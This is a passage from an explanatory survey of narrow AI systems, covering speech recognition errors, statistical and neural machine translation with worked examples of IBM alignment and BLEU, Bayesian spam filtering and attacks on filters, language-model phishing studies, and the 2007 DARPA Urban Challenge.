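Background noise and echoes change the features, which the acoustic model then compares with sounds it learned under different conditions. Both problems get worse as the speaker moves away from the microphone. In the 2007 meeting tests, one team's system had an error rate of 24.9 per cent when each person wore a microphone, well below the best result with distant microphones. When two people speak at once, their sounds add together in the same frame, but the hidden Markov model assumes a single sequence of phones.

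Accents caused a similar mismatch. Google had trained the first voice search partly on GOOG-411 calls, most of them from Americans, and British users found that it often misunderstood them. *Query Language Modeling for Voice Search* (Schalkwyk, Brants and colleagues, 2010) showed that the language model was also sensitive to the variety of English.

A recogniser could write only words in its vocabulary. One built before Barack Obama became well known could not produce his name and would have had to write something like "Alabama". The mistake could then cause an error in the next word, because the language model would be predicting from the wrong context. A million-word vocabulary left out fewer than 1 per cent of the words in Google searches, but the missing words were often names, which may be the most important part of a search.

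Speech recognisers made more errors on new topics and styles, even when every word was in their vocabulary. Lippmann observes that recognisers tuned for one collection of speech generally did worse on others. Chelba and colleagues report error rates on YouTube of 31.8 per cent for news-style videos from 2008 and 51.2 per cent for randomly chosen videos from a 2011 test. The two systems were not identical, but both had language models trained on billions of words from the web.

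The n-gram model also left out most of the conversation. Suppose two people are discussing an oil spill, and one says that it is hard to wreck a nice beach. A model that uses two preceding words predicts the next one from "hard to" alone. The oil spill does not affect its probabilities, and the transcript will probably read "recognise speech". Using more preceding words did not solve the problem. A million-word vocabulary allows 10<sup>18</sup> three-word sequences, and 230 billion words of text can contain fewer than one in four million of them. Each additional word of context multiplies the number of possible sequences by a million.

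Some early researchers had tried to use meaning directly. Hearsay-I, built at Carnegie Mellon in 1972, recognised spoken chess moves. It used the rules of chess and the position on the board to rule out moves that made no sense, but nobody could write comparable rules for ordinary conversation.

As Lippmann points out, people recognise speech very well even when it has no meaning, so a lack of understanding may not have been the main reason recognisers failed. In one experiment listeners misheard only 1.6 per cent of spoken letters, whether the letters spelled real words or nonsense. In another they got 1.5 per cent of nonsense syllables wrong. Telephone conversations were also much harder for machines to recognise than newspaper sentences, although the two had about the same perplexity. Lippmann concluded that better modelling of speech sounds could narrow the gap between machines and people.

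### Neural networks and current systems

The next large improvement came from the acoustic model, as Lippmann's argument would suggest. In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network to recognise phones. The network took several neighbouring frames as input and gave a probability for each hidden Markov state. The rest of the recogniser could stay as it was. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft applied the method to telephone conversations from a 2003 NIST test and reduced the error rate from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent.

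Gains were smaller on difficult YouTube recordings. Chelba and colleagues reported in 2012 that a neural acoustic model lowered the error rate from 52.8 to 49.4 per cent. A much larger language model gave the same reduction, and the two together lowered the rate to 45.4 per cent. By then the major speech groups were adopting neural networks. Later systems used them for the whole conversion from sound to text, without a separate pronunciation dictionary or hidden Markov models.

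In 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone conversations. Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) quotes a human error rate of 5.9 per cent on one part of the test. That is higher than Lippmann's figure for careful transcribers, so "human parity" depends partly on how carefully the people transcribe.

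*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is an ongoing comparison that covered 86 systems by March 2026. The lowest average error rate was 5.42 per cent on English clips of up to about 30 seconds and 7.32 per cent on longer recordings. The recordings include audiobooks, talks, interviews and company earnings calls. The scoring ignores punctuation and fillers such as "um", so the figures are not directly comparable with NIST's results for meetings.

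Six of the ten best systems on the short clips transcribe with a large language model, which can use far more context than the few words available to an n-gram model. Specialisation still helps slightly. NVIDIA's Parakeet model had an English error rate of 6.05 per cent in its English-only version and 6.32 per cent in a later version covering 25 languages. However, Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, a general-purpose model that also works with text and images, had a slightly lower error rate than either, at 6.02 per cent.

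## Statistical machine translation

Statistical translation used the same noisy-channel rule as speech recognition. To translate French into English, a program combined a language model of English with a translation model, which replaced the acoustic model and estimated how likely the French sentence was given a candidate English one. *A Statistical MT Tutorial Workbook* (Knight, 1999) describes the aim as analysing existing human translations to build general rules for translating new texts. Much of the material came from parliaments and international bodies that publish their proceedings in several languages. Older programs, some still on sale in 2008, relied on handwritten dictionaries and grammar rules.

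### Learning which words match

Pairing the sentences in a text with their translations is fairly easy, but the pairs do not show which word translates which. An alignment is a set of links between the words of the two sentences. *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) set out five models, later known as IBM Models 1 to 5, that assign a probability to every possible alignment.

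Expectation-maximisation estimates the links between words and the translation probabilities together, because each can be estimated from the other and neither is known at the start. The program begins with guessed probabilities, such as how often *cat* becomes *chat*, and uses them to work out the likely links. It then counts those links to improve the probabilities, and repeats both steps.

Suppose the training data are only two pairs, *le chat* / *the cat* and *le chien* / *the dog*. Model 1 starts by giving every English word a probability of 1/3 of producing each of the three French words. In the first pair, *the* and *cat* are equally likely to have produced each French word, so each gets half a count for *le* and half a count for *chat*. The second pair works the same way. Over both pairs, *the* gets one full count for *le* and half a count each for *chat* and *chien*. Dividing by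 its total of 2 gives new probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. *Cat* has half a count each for *le* and *chat*, so both get 1/2.

In the next round, *cat* explains *chat* twice as well as *the* does, and so gets two-thirds of the count. The probabilities change as follows:

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *the* produces *le* | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| *the* produces *chat* | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
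| *cat* produces *chat* | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| *cat* produces *le* | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

With more rounds, the probabilities of the correct matches approach 1. The program matches *chat* with *cat* only because *le* also appears with *dog*.

Model 1 ignores word order. Model 2 considers each word's position, and Model 3 adds the number of French words that each English word produces. Model 4 places words relative to one another, and Model 5 corrects a flaw in Models 3 and 4, which give some probability to impossible arrangements, such as two words in the same position.

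### Phrases, scores and search

Translating word by word turns *pommes de terre* into "apples of earth". By 2008 most statistical systems translated phrases, meaning any short runs of words, whether or not they were grammatical units. Developers ran the IBM models in both directions and merged the resulting links between words. The program then collected every pair of runs whose words were linked only to each other. If *potatoes* occurred in 200 of these pairs, and was paired with *pommes de terre* in 180 of them, the probability of the French phrase given the English one was 0.9. The phrase table could have many millions of entries.

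The noisy-channel rule multiplies two probabilities. Phrase-based systems generalised it to a weighted sum of logarithms:

score = *λ*<sub>1</sub> log *h*<sub>1</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub> log *h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *λ*<sub>n</sub> log *h*<sub>n</sub>

Each *h* measures one aspect of a candidate translation, such as its phrase probabilities, language model probability, length or amount of reordering. Each *λ* is a weight, and developers chose the weights that gave the best translations of a small set of sentences kept out of the main training.

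The choice of translation can depend on the weights. Suppose the phrase table gives "strong rain" a probability of 0.5 as a translation of *forte pluie* and "heavy rain" 0.05, while the language model gives "strong rain" a probability of one in 10 million and "heavy rain" one in 100,000. With base-10 logarithms and both weights set to 1, "strong rain" scores −0.3 − 7 = −7.3 and "heavy rain" scores −1.3 − 5 = −6.3, so the program correctly picks "heavy rain". If the language model's weight falls below 0.5, the program picks "strong rain" instead.

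The program also had to put the phrases in order. Simple systems applied a penalty that grew with the distance they jumped in the source sentence. Better systems also learned how often each phrase pair kept its place or swapped with its neighbour. Ten phrases can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so developers usually forbade jumps of more than about six words.

A sentence has too many possible translations to score them all in full, so the program uses beam search, which builds the English from left to right. At each step it extends its partial translations by one phrase, marks which source words each one has covered, and groups them by the number of words covered. It keeps only the best few in each group, perhaps 100. Each score includes an estimate for the words not yet translated, so that the program does not favour translations that cover the easy words first. As in speech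 recognition, this pruning can discard the best translation.

### BLEU

BLEU compares a machine's output with one or more human translations, called references. It calculates the share of the machine's single words that also occur in a reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it occurs in a reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty of *e*<sup>1 − *r*/*c*</sup> if the output's length of *c* words is less than the reference's length of *r* words.

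Suppose the reference translation is "the minister did not sign the agreement on Friday" and the machine produces "the minister did sign the agreement on Friday". All 8 words of the output match, as do 6 of 7 two-word runs, 4 of 6 three-word runs and 2 of 5 four-word runs. The geometric mean of these four proportions is 0.69. Because the output is one word short, the mean is multiplied by a penalty of 0.88. This gives a BLEU score of 0.61, or 61 on the usual 100-point scale, which is high for a sentence that states the opposite of the original.

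"On Friday the minister left the agreement unsigned" has the right meaning but scores zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference. In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set and often use several references, which partly offsets such cases. BLEU is most useful for comparing versions of one system, and less reliable for comparing systems of different kinds. Padó, Galley and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating MT output with entailment technology*, noted that BLEU often correlated poorly with people's ratings of accuracy and fluency for the best systems of the time.

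### Two trillion words

Paired texts are scarce, but a language model needs only text in the target language, which the web had in large amounts. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google (2007) tested how much this text could help. They trained n-gram models on up to two trillion words and punctuation marks, storing as many as 300 billion word sequences across many machines.

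Kneser-Ney smoothing, the best standard way to handle sequences that never occurred in training, is slow on such a large collection. Brants and colleagues used a cruder method they named "stupid backoff". If the full sequence occurs in the training text, its score is its relative frequency. If not, the program drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by 0.4.

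Suppose the program is scoring "sign" after "the envoy declined to", and neither the five-word sequence nor "envoy declined to sign" occurs in the training text. If "declined to" occurs 10,000 times and "declined to sign" 300 times, the score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.03, or 0.0048. The scores for all possible next words do not add up to 1, so they are not true probabilities, but the search only compares them. Stupid backoff did worse than Kneser-Ney on small collections and approached its quality as the data grew.

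BLEU scores on an Arabic–English test kept rising with more text, but more and more slowly. With Kneser-Ney smoothing, the score rose from about 36 points with 13 million words to about 38 with 237 million, a gain of roughly 0.6 points per doubling. With general web pages, the largest collection, each doubling added only about 0.15 points. At that rate, one more point would take about a hundred times as much text. The slowdown may be partly because web pages resemble news reports less than the smaller collections did.

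### How good the systems were in 2008

NIST (2008) tested translation into English from Arabic, Chinese and Urdu, and from English into Chinese. The texts into English were news reports and posts from web forums, each with four professional reference translations. In the main track, all teams had to train on the same limited data. Google's system came first in Arabic and Urdu, and in Chinese its score was statistically indistinguishable from the three above it. Its BLEU scores into English were:

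| Language | All texts | News | Web forums | All texts, unlimited training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 45.6 | 51.6 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 32.0 |
| Urdu | 22.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 | not entered |

Scores fell far more when systems translated forum posts instead of news than they rose when training data was unlimited. Scores for different languages are not strictly comparable because the texts differed, but Urdu probably scored lowest because there was much less paired text to learn from. NIST cautioned that no single measure captured every aspect of a system's performance.

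The 2008 Workshop on Machine Translation, which covered European languages, relied more on human judges. Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues had people rank several systems' translations of the same sentence. For news translated from English into German, the judges rated some commercial rule-based programs at least as highly as the best statistical ones, a result one would not have expected from their BLEU scores.

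The great advantage of statistical systems was that developers could add languages quickly. Google Translate offered 34 languages by the end of 2008, up from 13 at the start of the year. That made 1,122 possible translation directions, most of them with little paired text, so the service translated many by way of English, which lost information. Spanish and French each have a familiar and a formal word for "you", but English uses "you" for both, so a program translating from Spanish to French through English had to pick a French form without knowing which form the Spanish writer had used.

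### Which errors more data could fix

In German, part of the verb often comes at the end of the clause:

*Der Minister hat den Vertrag, den die Opposition seit Monaten kritisiert, am Freitag nicht unterschrieben.*

The German sentence *Der Minister hat den Vertrag, den die Opposition seit Monaten kritisiert, am Freitag nicht unterschrieben* means "On Friday the minister did not sign the treaty, which the opposition has been criticising for months". In English "not sign" belongs near "minister", but in German ten words separate *hat* from *nicht unterschrieben* ("not signed"). A phrase-based program with a limit of six words cannot move the phrase that far. It might produce "The minister has the treaty, which the opposition for months criticised, on Friday not signed". It could also lose the "not", because alignment programs often failed to link negation words, which left the phrase table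 with pairs that lacked the negation.

Pronouns caused trouble because systems translated each sentence separately. In "The council bought a table. It is heavy", the French for "it" should be *elle*, because *table* is feminine. If the council had bought a desk (*bureau*, masculine), the correct pronoun would be *il*, but a system translating "It is heavy" by itself could not determine which to use.

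The correct translation of some words depends on the situation. A system trained on parliamentary debates might translate a diner's "The bill, please" as a request for draft legislation. "Is the bill ready?" is harder, since a diner or a member of parliament could ask it.

More data helped correct errors that depended on a few neighbouring words. It supplied missing vocabulary, idioms such as "heavy rain", and the restaurant sense of "The bill, please". Enough Spanish–French text would also have removed the need to translate through English. But however much text a five-word language model is trained on, it predicts each word from only the four before it and cannot identify who is asking about the bill.

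A 2005 experiment by Michael Collins and colleagues suggests that the German word-order problem came mainly from the design of the translation systems. The researchers used a grammatical analysis to move German verbs into their English positions before training and translation. BLEU rose from 25.2 to 26.8 with no additional paired text. The gain is modest, but BLEU may understate it because moving one verb to the right place changes only a few short word sequences.

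### Neural translation and general-purpose models

In 2014 Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google translated with a single neural network. An encoder turned the whole source sentence into a list of numbers, and a decoder produced the translation from it word by word. The system scored 34.8 BLEU from English to French, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. The same year Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention, which lets the decoder give different weights to different source words at each step. Attention works like an alignment, but the network learns it together with the rest of the task. The system had no phrase table and no limit on how far words could move, so German verbs became much easier to place.

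Google began switching its translation service to neural translation in 2016. It reported that the neural system made about 60 per cent fewer errors than its phrase-based system in human comparisons on several major language pairs. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, a network built around attention, which scored 41.8 BLEU on the same English–French test.

Neural translation systems needed a lot of paired text. In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained a neural system and a phrase-based one on only 400,000 words of English–Spanish text. The neural system scored 1.6 BLEU, compared with 16.4 for the phrase-based one.

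These neural systems were still specialised in translation, and general-purpose language models have since overtaken them. The 2008 workshop has grown into the annual Conference on Machine Translation, still abbreviated WMT. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best system in 9 of 11 language pairs. The next year, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other systems in 14 pairs, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025). *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) adds that dedicated neural services such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below large language models on every task.

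Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs in 2025, partly because the translation agencies' work was uneven. The quality of machine translation also varied by language. In Icelandic, the human translation scored 20 points higher than the best machine translation on a 100-point scale.

Automatic scores were misleading again, although they now came from neural networks rather than BLEU. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fairly small language model trained further for translation, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it well below the best systems. It still led the category for small open models. By then general and dedicated systems had become harder to tell apart, since nearly all the teams had started from a language model and most had trained it further on translation.

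The 2025 test supplied whole documents, so a system could use earlier sentences to work out what a pronoun referred to. GPT-4.1 translated 97 per cent of the material as whole documents, while some small models managed only about a third and had to translate the rest paragraph by paragraph. Kocmi and colleagues found that even the best systems had trouble with grammatical gender in some languages and with specialist terms. Speech was the hardest material, probably because errors in the automatic transcripts carried over into the translations.

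In 2026 the organisers broadened the task by giving systems instructions about tone, glossaries and format along with the text (WMT, 2026). In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used an automatic judge to rank the entries in 21 language pairs. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 was consistently near the top, but so were Wayfinder and Lumen, two systems prepared specially for translation. Their exact order deserves little weight because the automatic rankings of 2025 were misleading.

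Specialised work now often means making better use of general models. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models produce and refine several translations of each passage, then compare them in pairs to choose the best. The older approach of building systems from dictionaries and rules is still sometimes used. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) includes one such system, for Northern Sámi and English.

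## Spam filtering

Spam filtering is the simplest case of a useful but narrow skill that a program learned from examples. A filter only has to choose between delivering a message and blocking it, whereas a translation program has to compose whole sentences. In a 2005 test, the best filter could catch 98 per cent of spam while blocking one good message in a thousand.

As with game search, spam-filtering methods could be reused for other tasks. In *Email Spam Filtering*, Cormack (2008) mentions using the spam filter Bogofilter to sort quite different data by turning each property of an item into a nonsense word.

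### Naive Bayes

The first filters followed handwritten rules. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, found that the word "click" appeared in 79.7 per cent of his spam and 1.2 per cent of his good mail. A few such rules removed most spam. After six months of writing them, however, he found that the last few per cent was very hard to catch and that stricter rules blocked more good mail.

Statistical filters weigh all the words together. Let *W* stand for the words in a message. Bayes' rule, which speech recognisers used to choose between phrases, gives the probability that the message is spam:

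P(spam | *W*) = P(*W* | spam) × P(spam) / P(*W*)

The same rule gives the probability that the message is good. Dividing the first probability by the second removes P(*W*) and leaves the odds:

P(spam | *W*) / P(good | *W*) = [P(spam) / P(good)] × [P(*W* | spam) / P(*W* | good)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, the ratio of spam to good mail before the filter examines the message. The filter cannot calculate the second bracket directly by counting messages, because hardly any two contain exactly the same words. Naive Bayes therefore assumes that words occur independently of one another within spam and within good mail. The filter can then divide each word's frequency in spam by its frequency in good mail and multiply these ratios together to get the second bracket.

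Suppose spam and good mail are equally common, so the prior odds of spam are 1 to 1. A message contains "free", which appears in 20 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of good mail, and "meeting", which appears in 1 per cent of spam and 10 per cent of good mail. The ratios of spam frequency to good-mail frequency are 20 and 0.1, so the odds become 20 × 0.1 = 2 to 1, and the probability of spam is 2/3, or 67 per cent. Another word with a ratio of 0.1 would lower the odds to 0.2 to 1 and the probability to about 17 per cent.

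Training consists of counting how many spam messages and how many good messages contain each word. If "money" occurs in 100 of 1,000 spam messages and 5 of 1,000 good ones, its ratio is 20. A word that has occurred in three spam messages and no good ones would have an infinite ratio, and the filter would classify any message containing it as spam. Developers avoid this by adding a small number to each count. Adding 1 would give this word a ratio of 4.

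The independence assumption is false. "Sildenafil" is the generic name of Viagra, and messages that contain one name often contain the other, so naive Bayes counts much the same evidence twice. Its probabilities are often far too close to 0 or 1, but they usually fall on the correct side of 0.5.

Sahami, Dumais and colleagues applied the method to e-mail in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998). On 251 test messages, a filter that used only words caught 94.3 per cent of the junk but blocked 6.6 per cent of the good mail. They then added about 35 phrases, such as "only $", and about 20 other clues, such as whether the message had arrived at night. Most of the 20 clues came from one short meeting. The new version caught 98.3 per cent of the junk and blocked no good mail.

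In another test, on one person's mail for a week, the filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and blocked 3 of 177 good ones. One of the three began "Check out this spam..." and then quoted a junk message in full. Any reader would have known why the sender had forwarded it, but nearly all its words came from the spam it quoted.

Graham's essay made the approach popular, though he told the interviewer Haskins that he had only invented a variant that worked well and was easy to implement. His filter combined the 15 words or codes whose spam probabilities were furthest from 50 per cent. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no good mail. Some of the clues would not have occurred to a person writing rules. For example, "ff0000", the web code for bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

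Graham had trained and tested the filter on his own mail, which made the task easier. He often received messages about the programming language Lisp, and no spam mentioned it, so the word was strong evidence that a message was legitimate. He recommended training a separate filter for each user, partly because spammers would find it harder to evade thousands of different filters than one.

### What filters had added by 2008

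By 2008 a typical filter also considered who had sent a message. Organisations compiled blacklists of computers that sent spam, using complaints and "spam traps", which are addresses that no one has a legitimate reason to write to. A filter could look up the sending computer in these lists as each message arrived. Other services stored a compact fingerprint of each message that a user reported, so that other people's filters could block further copies. Spammers responded by varying each copy slightly and by sending thousands of copies within minutes, before reports could come in.

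SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, combined such evidence by adding up points from about 800 tests and treating a total above 5 as spam. Cormack shows its result for a message that linked to a site called "vvesternunion", spelled with two v's to look like a w. The Bayesian test put the probability of spam at 52 per cent, so it added no points. The message still scored 10.2 points, of which 7.1 came from two blacklists that included the site.

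Methods of weighing the words had improved too. Logistic regression gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message to get a total *s*, and calculates the probability of spam as

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>)

After each training message, a logistic regression filter changes the weight of every word in it by *δ*(*y* − *p*), where *y* is 1 for spam and 0 for good mail, *p* is the filter's estimate of the probability that the message is spam, and *δ* is the step size. If *δ* is 0.1 and the filter gives a good message a 70 per cent probability of being spam, the weight of each word in the message falls by 0.07. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight separately, but logistic regression adjusts the weights together, so "Viagra" and "sildenafil" split the weight gained from spam that contains both. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, found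 that logistic regression missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes when both blocked the same share of good mail.

Spam filters could also use compression models, which predict each character from the ones before it and so do not need to divide a message into words. A misspelling affects only a few of the predictions. The better a model's predictions, the fewer bits it needs to store the text. The filter has one model trained on spam and another trained on good mail, and it chooses the class whose model needs fewer bits. Each bit saved doubles the ratio of probabilities, so a message that takes 2,000 bits with the spam model and 2,010 with the other is 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000, times more probable under the spam model.

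### The TREC spam track

Filter makers published impressive figures, but they tested on different mail. From 2005 to 2007 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by NIST, ran a common test called the spam track. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reports on the first year, when the track tested 53 filters from 17 organisations on 318,482 messages.

Privacy was the main obstacle to testing filters on real mail, since few people will let strangers publish their messages, and their correspondents would have to agree as well. The organisers used three private collections, whose owners ran the filters themselves, and one public collection. The good mail in the public collection came from the energy company Enron, whose messages had become public during a federal investigation. The organisers added recent spam and altered it so that it seemed to have reached the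 same people in the same period.

Each filter received the messages in order of arrival. It classified each one, gave it a score for how likely it was to be spam, and then received the correct answer. The two basic measures were the share of good mail blocked and the share of spam missed. A filter can improve either at the expense of the other by changing the score at which it blocks a message, as these results on the public collection illustrate:

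| Filter | Good mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| Bogofilter | 0.01% | 10.47% |
| Compression model | 0.23% | 0.95% |
| SpamAssassin, Bayesian part only | 0.25% | 1.29% |
| CRM114 | 2.56% | 0.15% |

Bogofilter missed eleven times as much spam as the compression model, mainly because it was set more cautiously. If the compression model had been set to block only 0.01 per cent of good mail, it would have missed 9.89 per cent of spam. To compare filters regardless of setting, the organisers calculated how often a filter would give a random good message a higher spam score than a random spam message. The compression model, from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, had the best result, at 0.02 per cent, or one pair in 5,000.

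Cormack cites a study in which Hotmail users misjudged about 3 per cent of their own messages. The users had probably looked at each message only briefly, so the comparison with filters is rough, but the best filters were at least as consistent as a hurried person.

It was unrealistic to assume that users would correct every error immediately. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) describes a harder test, in which filters received the correct label for a message only after classifying about 1,000 more. For OSBF-Lua, arguably the best filter that year, the share of pairs of spam and legitimate messages ranked in the wrong order on the English public collection rose from 0.054 per cent with immediate correction to 0.167 per cent with delayed correction.

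*TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) describes the last public collection, which contained every message that one server received between April and July 2007. Two-thirds of the 75,419 messages were spam. *Overview of TREC 2007* (Voorhees, 2007) reports that filters had improved again but did worse when corrections came late or when only some users supplied them. The track then ended.

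### Why blocking good mail is the worse error

A filter can let spam into the inbox, which wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, or it can send a good message to the spam folder, where it may go unread. Graham thought the second error was about ten times worse for most users. He also noticed that it becomes more dangerous as filters improve, because people stop checking the spam folder.

If blocking a good message does *k* times as much harm as delivering a spam message, a filter should block only when the odds of spam exceed *k* to 1. Sahami and colleagues required a probability of 99.9 per cent, which is equivalent to a *k* of 999. By that standard, the message about a free meeting should go to the inbox, because its probability of being spam is only 67 per cent.

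No single value of *k* suits every message. Cormack points out that someone expecting an electronic ticket will notice it is missing and look for it, but a message from a spouse saying "come home right away" may be found too late. Some spam is also much worse than a nuisance, particularly if it carries a virus or tries to steal a password.

### The contest with spammers

Spammers could change their messages to evade filters, most simply by misspelling words that the filters had learned to recognise, as in "vi@gra". This worked only until filters were trained on the new spelling, which they would then treat as stronger evidence of spam than the correct one, because it almost never appeared in legitimate mail.

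Spammers also put their text in pictures, where filters that analysed words could not detect it. Developers tried to extract the text, and spammers added distortion and specks of colour to prevent this. In 2008, Cormack thought the value of special techniques for images was still unproven. Filters could sometimes catch these messages by other signs, including the distortion.

Good-word attacks add words typical of legitimate mail to spam. In 2005 Lowd and Meek tested them on filters trained with half a million Hotmail messages, and calculated how many extra words would get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them. Words common in news reports or ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. With the best list for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against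 logistic regression.

An attacker who could send test messages through the filter needed fewer words. The attacker starts with one message that the filter delivers and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until a single word tips it into spam. The attacker then adds dictionary words to this borderline message, one by one, and notes which get it delivered. After about 62,000 test messages, 29 words would defeat naive Bayes. Logistic regression took about 69,000 tests but then only 9 words. It was more accurate in normal use, but it gave some words very large weights, which an attacker could exploit.

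Such an attack is a clear example of brittleness. A reader would still recognise an advertisement for pills with nine irrelevant words at the bottom, but the filter modelled word statistics rather than the sender's purpose, so adding those words could reverse its decision.

After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on some of the altered messages, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. However, the spammers in this experiment kept using the same word lists, and real spammers could look for new words. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes another proposed defence, treating as neutral any word that an attacker could easily guess.

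Attackers could also exploit retraining. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed that spam filled with ordinary words could cause a filter to treat those words as signs of spam and block legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the filter unusable.

Real spammers seem to have been less successful than these experiments might suggest. Cormack found that spam from 2006 was no harder to filter than spam from 2005, and concluded that spammers had not defeated content-based filters. His test used recorded mail, so spammers could not adapt to the filters being tested. Still, most spammers wrote for millions of recipients with different filters, and could not tune each message as Lowd and Meek had done.

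### Machine-written phishing

Phishers pose as a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money. They used to send either crude messages in bulk or carefully written ones to a few targets. Language models have made it easy to write a different, well-worded message for every recipient, which weakens older defences such as recognising typical wording and matching copies.

In late 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues published an experiment in which 101 people received phishing messages. When a language model researched the recipients online and wrote the messages, 54 per cent clicked the link. Messages by human experts did equally well, while generic phishing messages got 12 per cent to click. The groups were too small to show that the model and the experts were exactly equal, but the gap between tailored and generic messages is large.

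The same experiment tested language models as filters by having them judge the intention behind a message. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, identified well over 90 per cent of the phishing messages, including some that people had thought harmless, and raised few false alarms. Much stronger models have appeared since.

Mail providers also rely on evidence that doesn't depend on how well a message is written. In September 2025 Microsoft described a phishing campaign that its filters had blocked the month before. The attackers used a small company's hijacked account and attached an image file that was disguised as a PDF and led to a fake sign-in page. They hid the file's instructions among business terms such as "revenue" and "shares", in code that Microsoft judged a language model had probably written. The filters still caught the messages because the attackers had addressed them to their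 own account and hidden the real recipients, the attachment type was suspicious, and the link led to a site already known for phishing.

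## Autonomous driving after the 2007 Urban Challenge

A driverless car has to work out where it is, track other vehicles, choose a route, obey traffic rules and steer at the same time, whereas a spam filter makes one decision about each message. In 2008 the driverless car was the most successful example of many abilities working together in one machine. Its engineers wrote a separate module for each ability and decided in advance how the modules would use one another's results.

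### The race

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began holding races for driverless vehicles because Congress wanted a third of military ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. No vehicle finished the first race, held in the desert in March 2004. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar race, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours.

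The Urban Challenge took place on 3 November 2007 on the streets of a former air force base in Victorville, California. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) reports that 89 teams registered and that DARPA narrowed them down to 11 finalists through a series of tests. The finalists drove at up to 30 miles per hour among one another and about 50 cars with human drivers. They had to obey California's traffic rules, take turns at four-way stops, merge into moving traffic, pass parked cars, park, and turn round when a road was blocked.

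*The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reports that DARPA gave the teams a digital road map 24 hours before the start. On race day, each team received a list of checkpoints its car had to reach. A DARPA driver followed each car and could pause it or shut it down by radio. DARPA added time penalties for mistakes and dangerous driving.

Six cars finished, three of them without human intervention. Boss, from a team led by Carnegie Mellon University, won by driving about 55 miles in 4 hours, 10 minutes and 20 seconds. Stanford's Junior and Virginia Tech's Odin finished 19 and 26 minutes behind Boss. According to The Engineer, the prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $500,000. Cars from the University of Pennsylvania, Cornell University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also finished, though the last two exceeded the six-hour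 limit.

The Urban Challenge course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues (2008) acknowledge in *Junior* that their car, also called Junior, could not handle traffic lights and that they had never tested it with pedestrians or bicycles. DARPA also cleared traffic jams by pausing cars, and Junior spent almost 78 minutes paused. Montemerlo and colleagues were unsure whether any of the robots would have coped with a lasting jam.

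### What Boss could detect

Boss was a modified Chevrolet Tahoe with ten processors. It relied mainly on radar and on lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. A spinning lidar on the roof, with 64 lasers, covered every direction to about 70 metres. Other lidars and radars had a narrower view but a longer range, and the radars also measured speed directly. Two pods above the front doors could turn to point a lidar and a radar down a side street. Cameras played only a small part because the team thought direct measurements of distance and speed were more useful in this race than images, which contain more information but are harder to interpret.

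Boss estimated its position by combining GPS with motion sensors and wheel measurements. This estimate was accurate to about 10 centimetres at best, but a few overhanging branches could interrupt the signal that corrected GPS errors, and recovering it took about half an hour. Boss therefore also compared the painted lines on the road with a lane map that the team had drawn by hand from aerial photographs.

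If the map shows a lane 4 metres wide, each painted edge should be 2 metres from the centre. If the lasers detect a line apparently 2.3 metres from the centre, the car's estimated position is probably wrong by 0.3 metres. The program averaged such errors over each metre of travel and added part of the average to a running correction. In one test the team put aluminium caps over the GPS antennas, and Boss stayed in its lane for more than 3.5 miles. During the race the position error reached a maximum of 2.5 metres, so without the map Boss would probably sometimes have been in the wrong lane or off the road.

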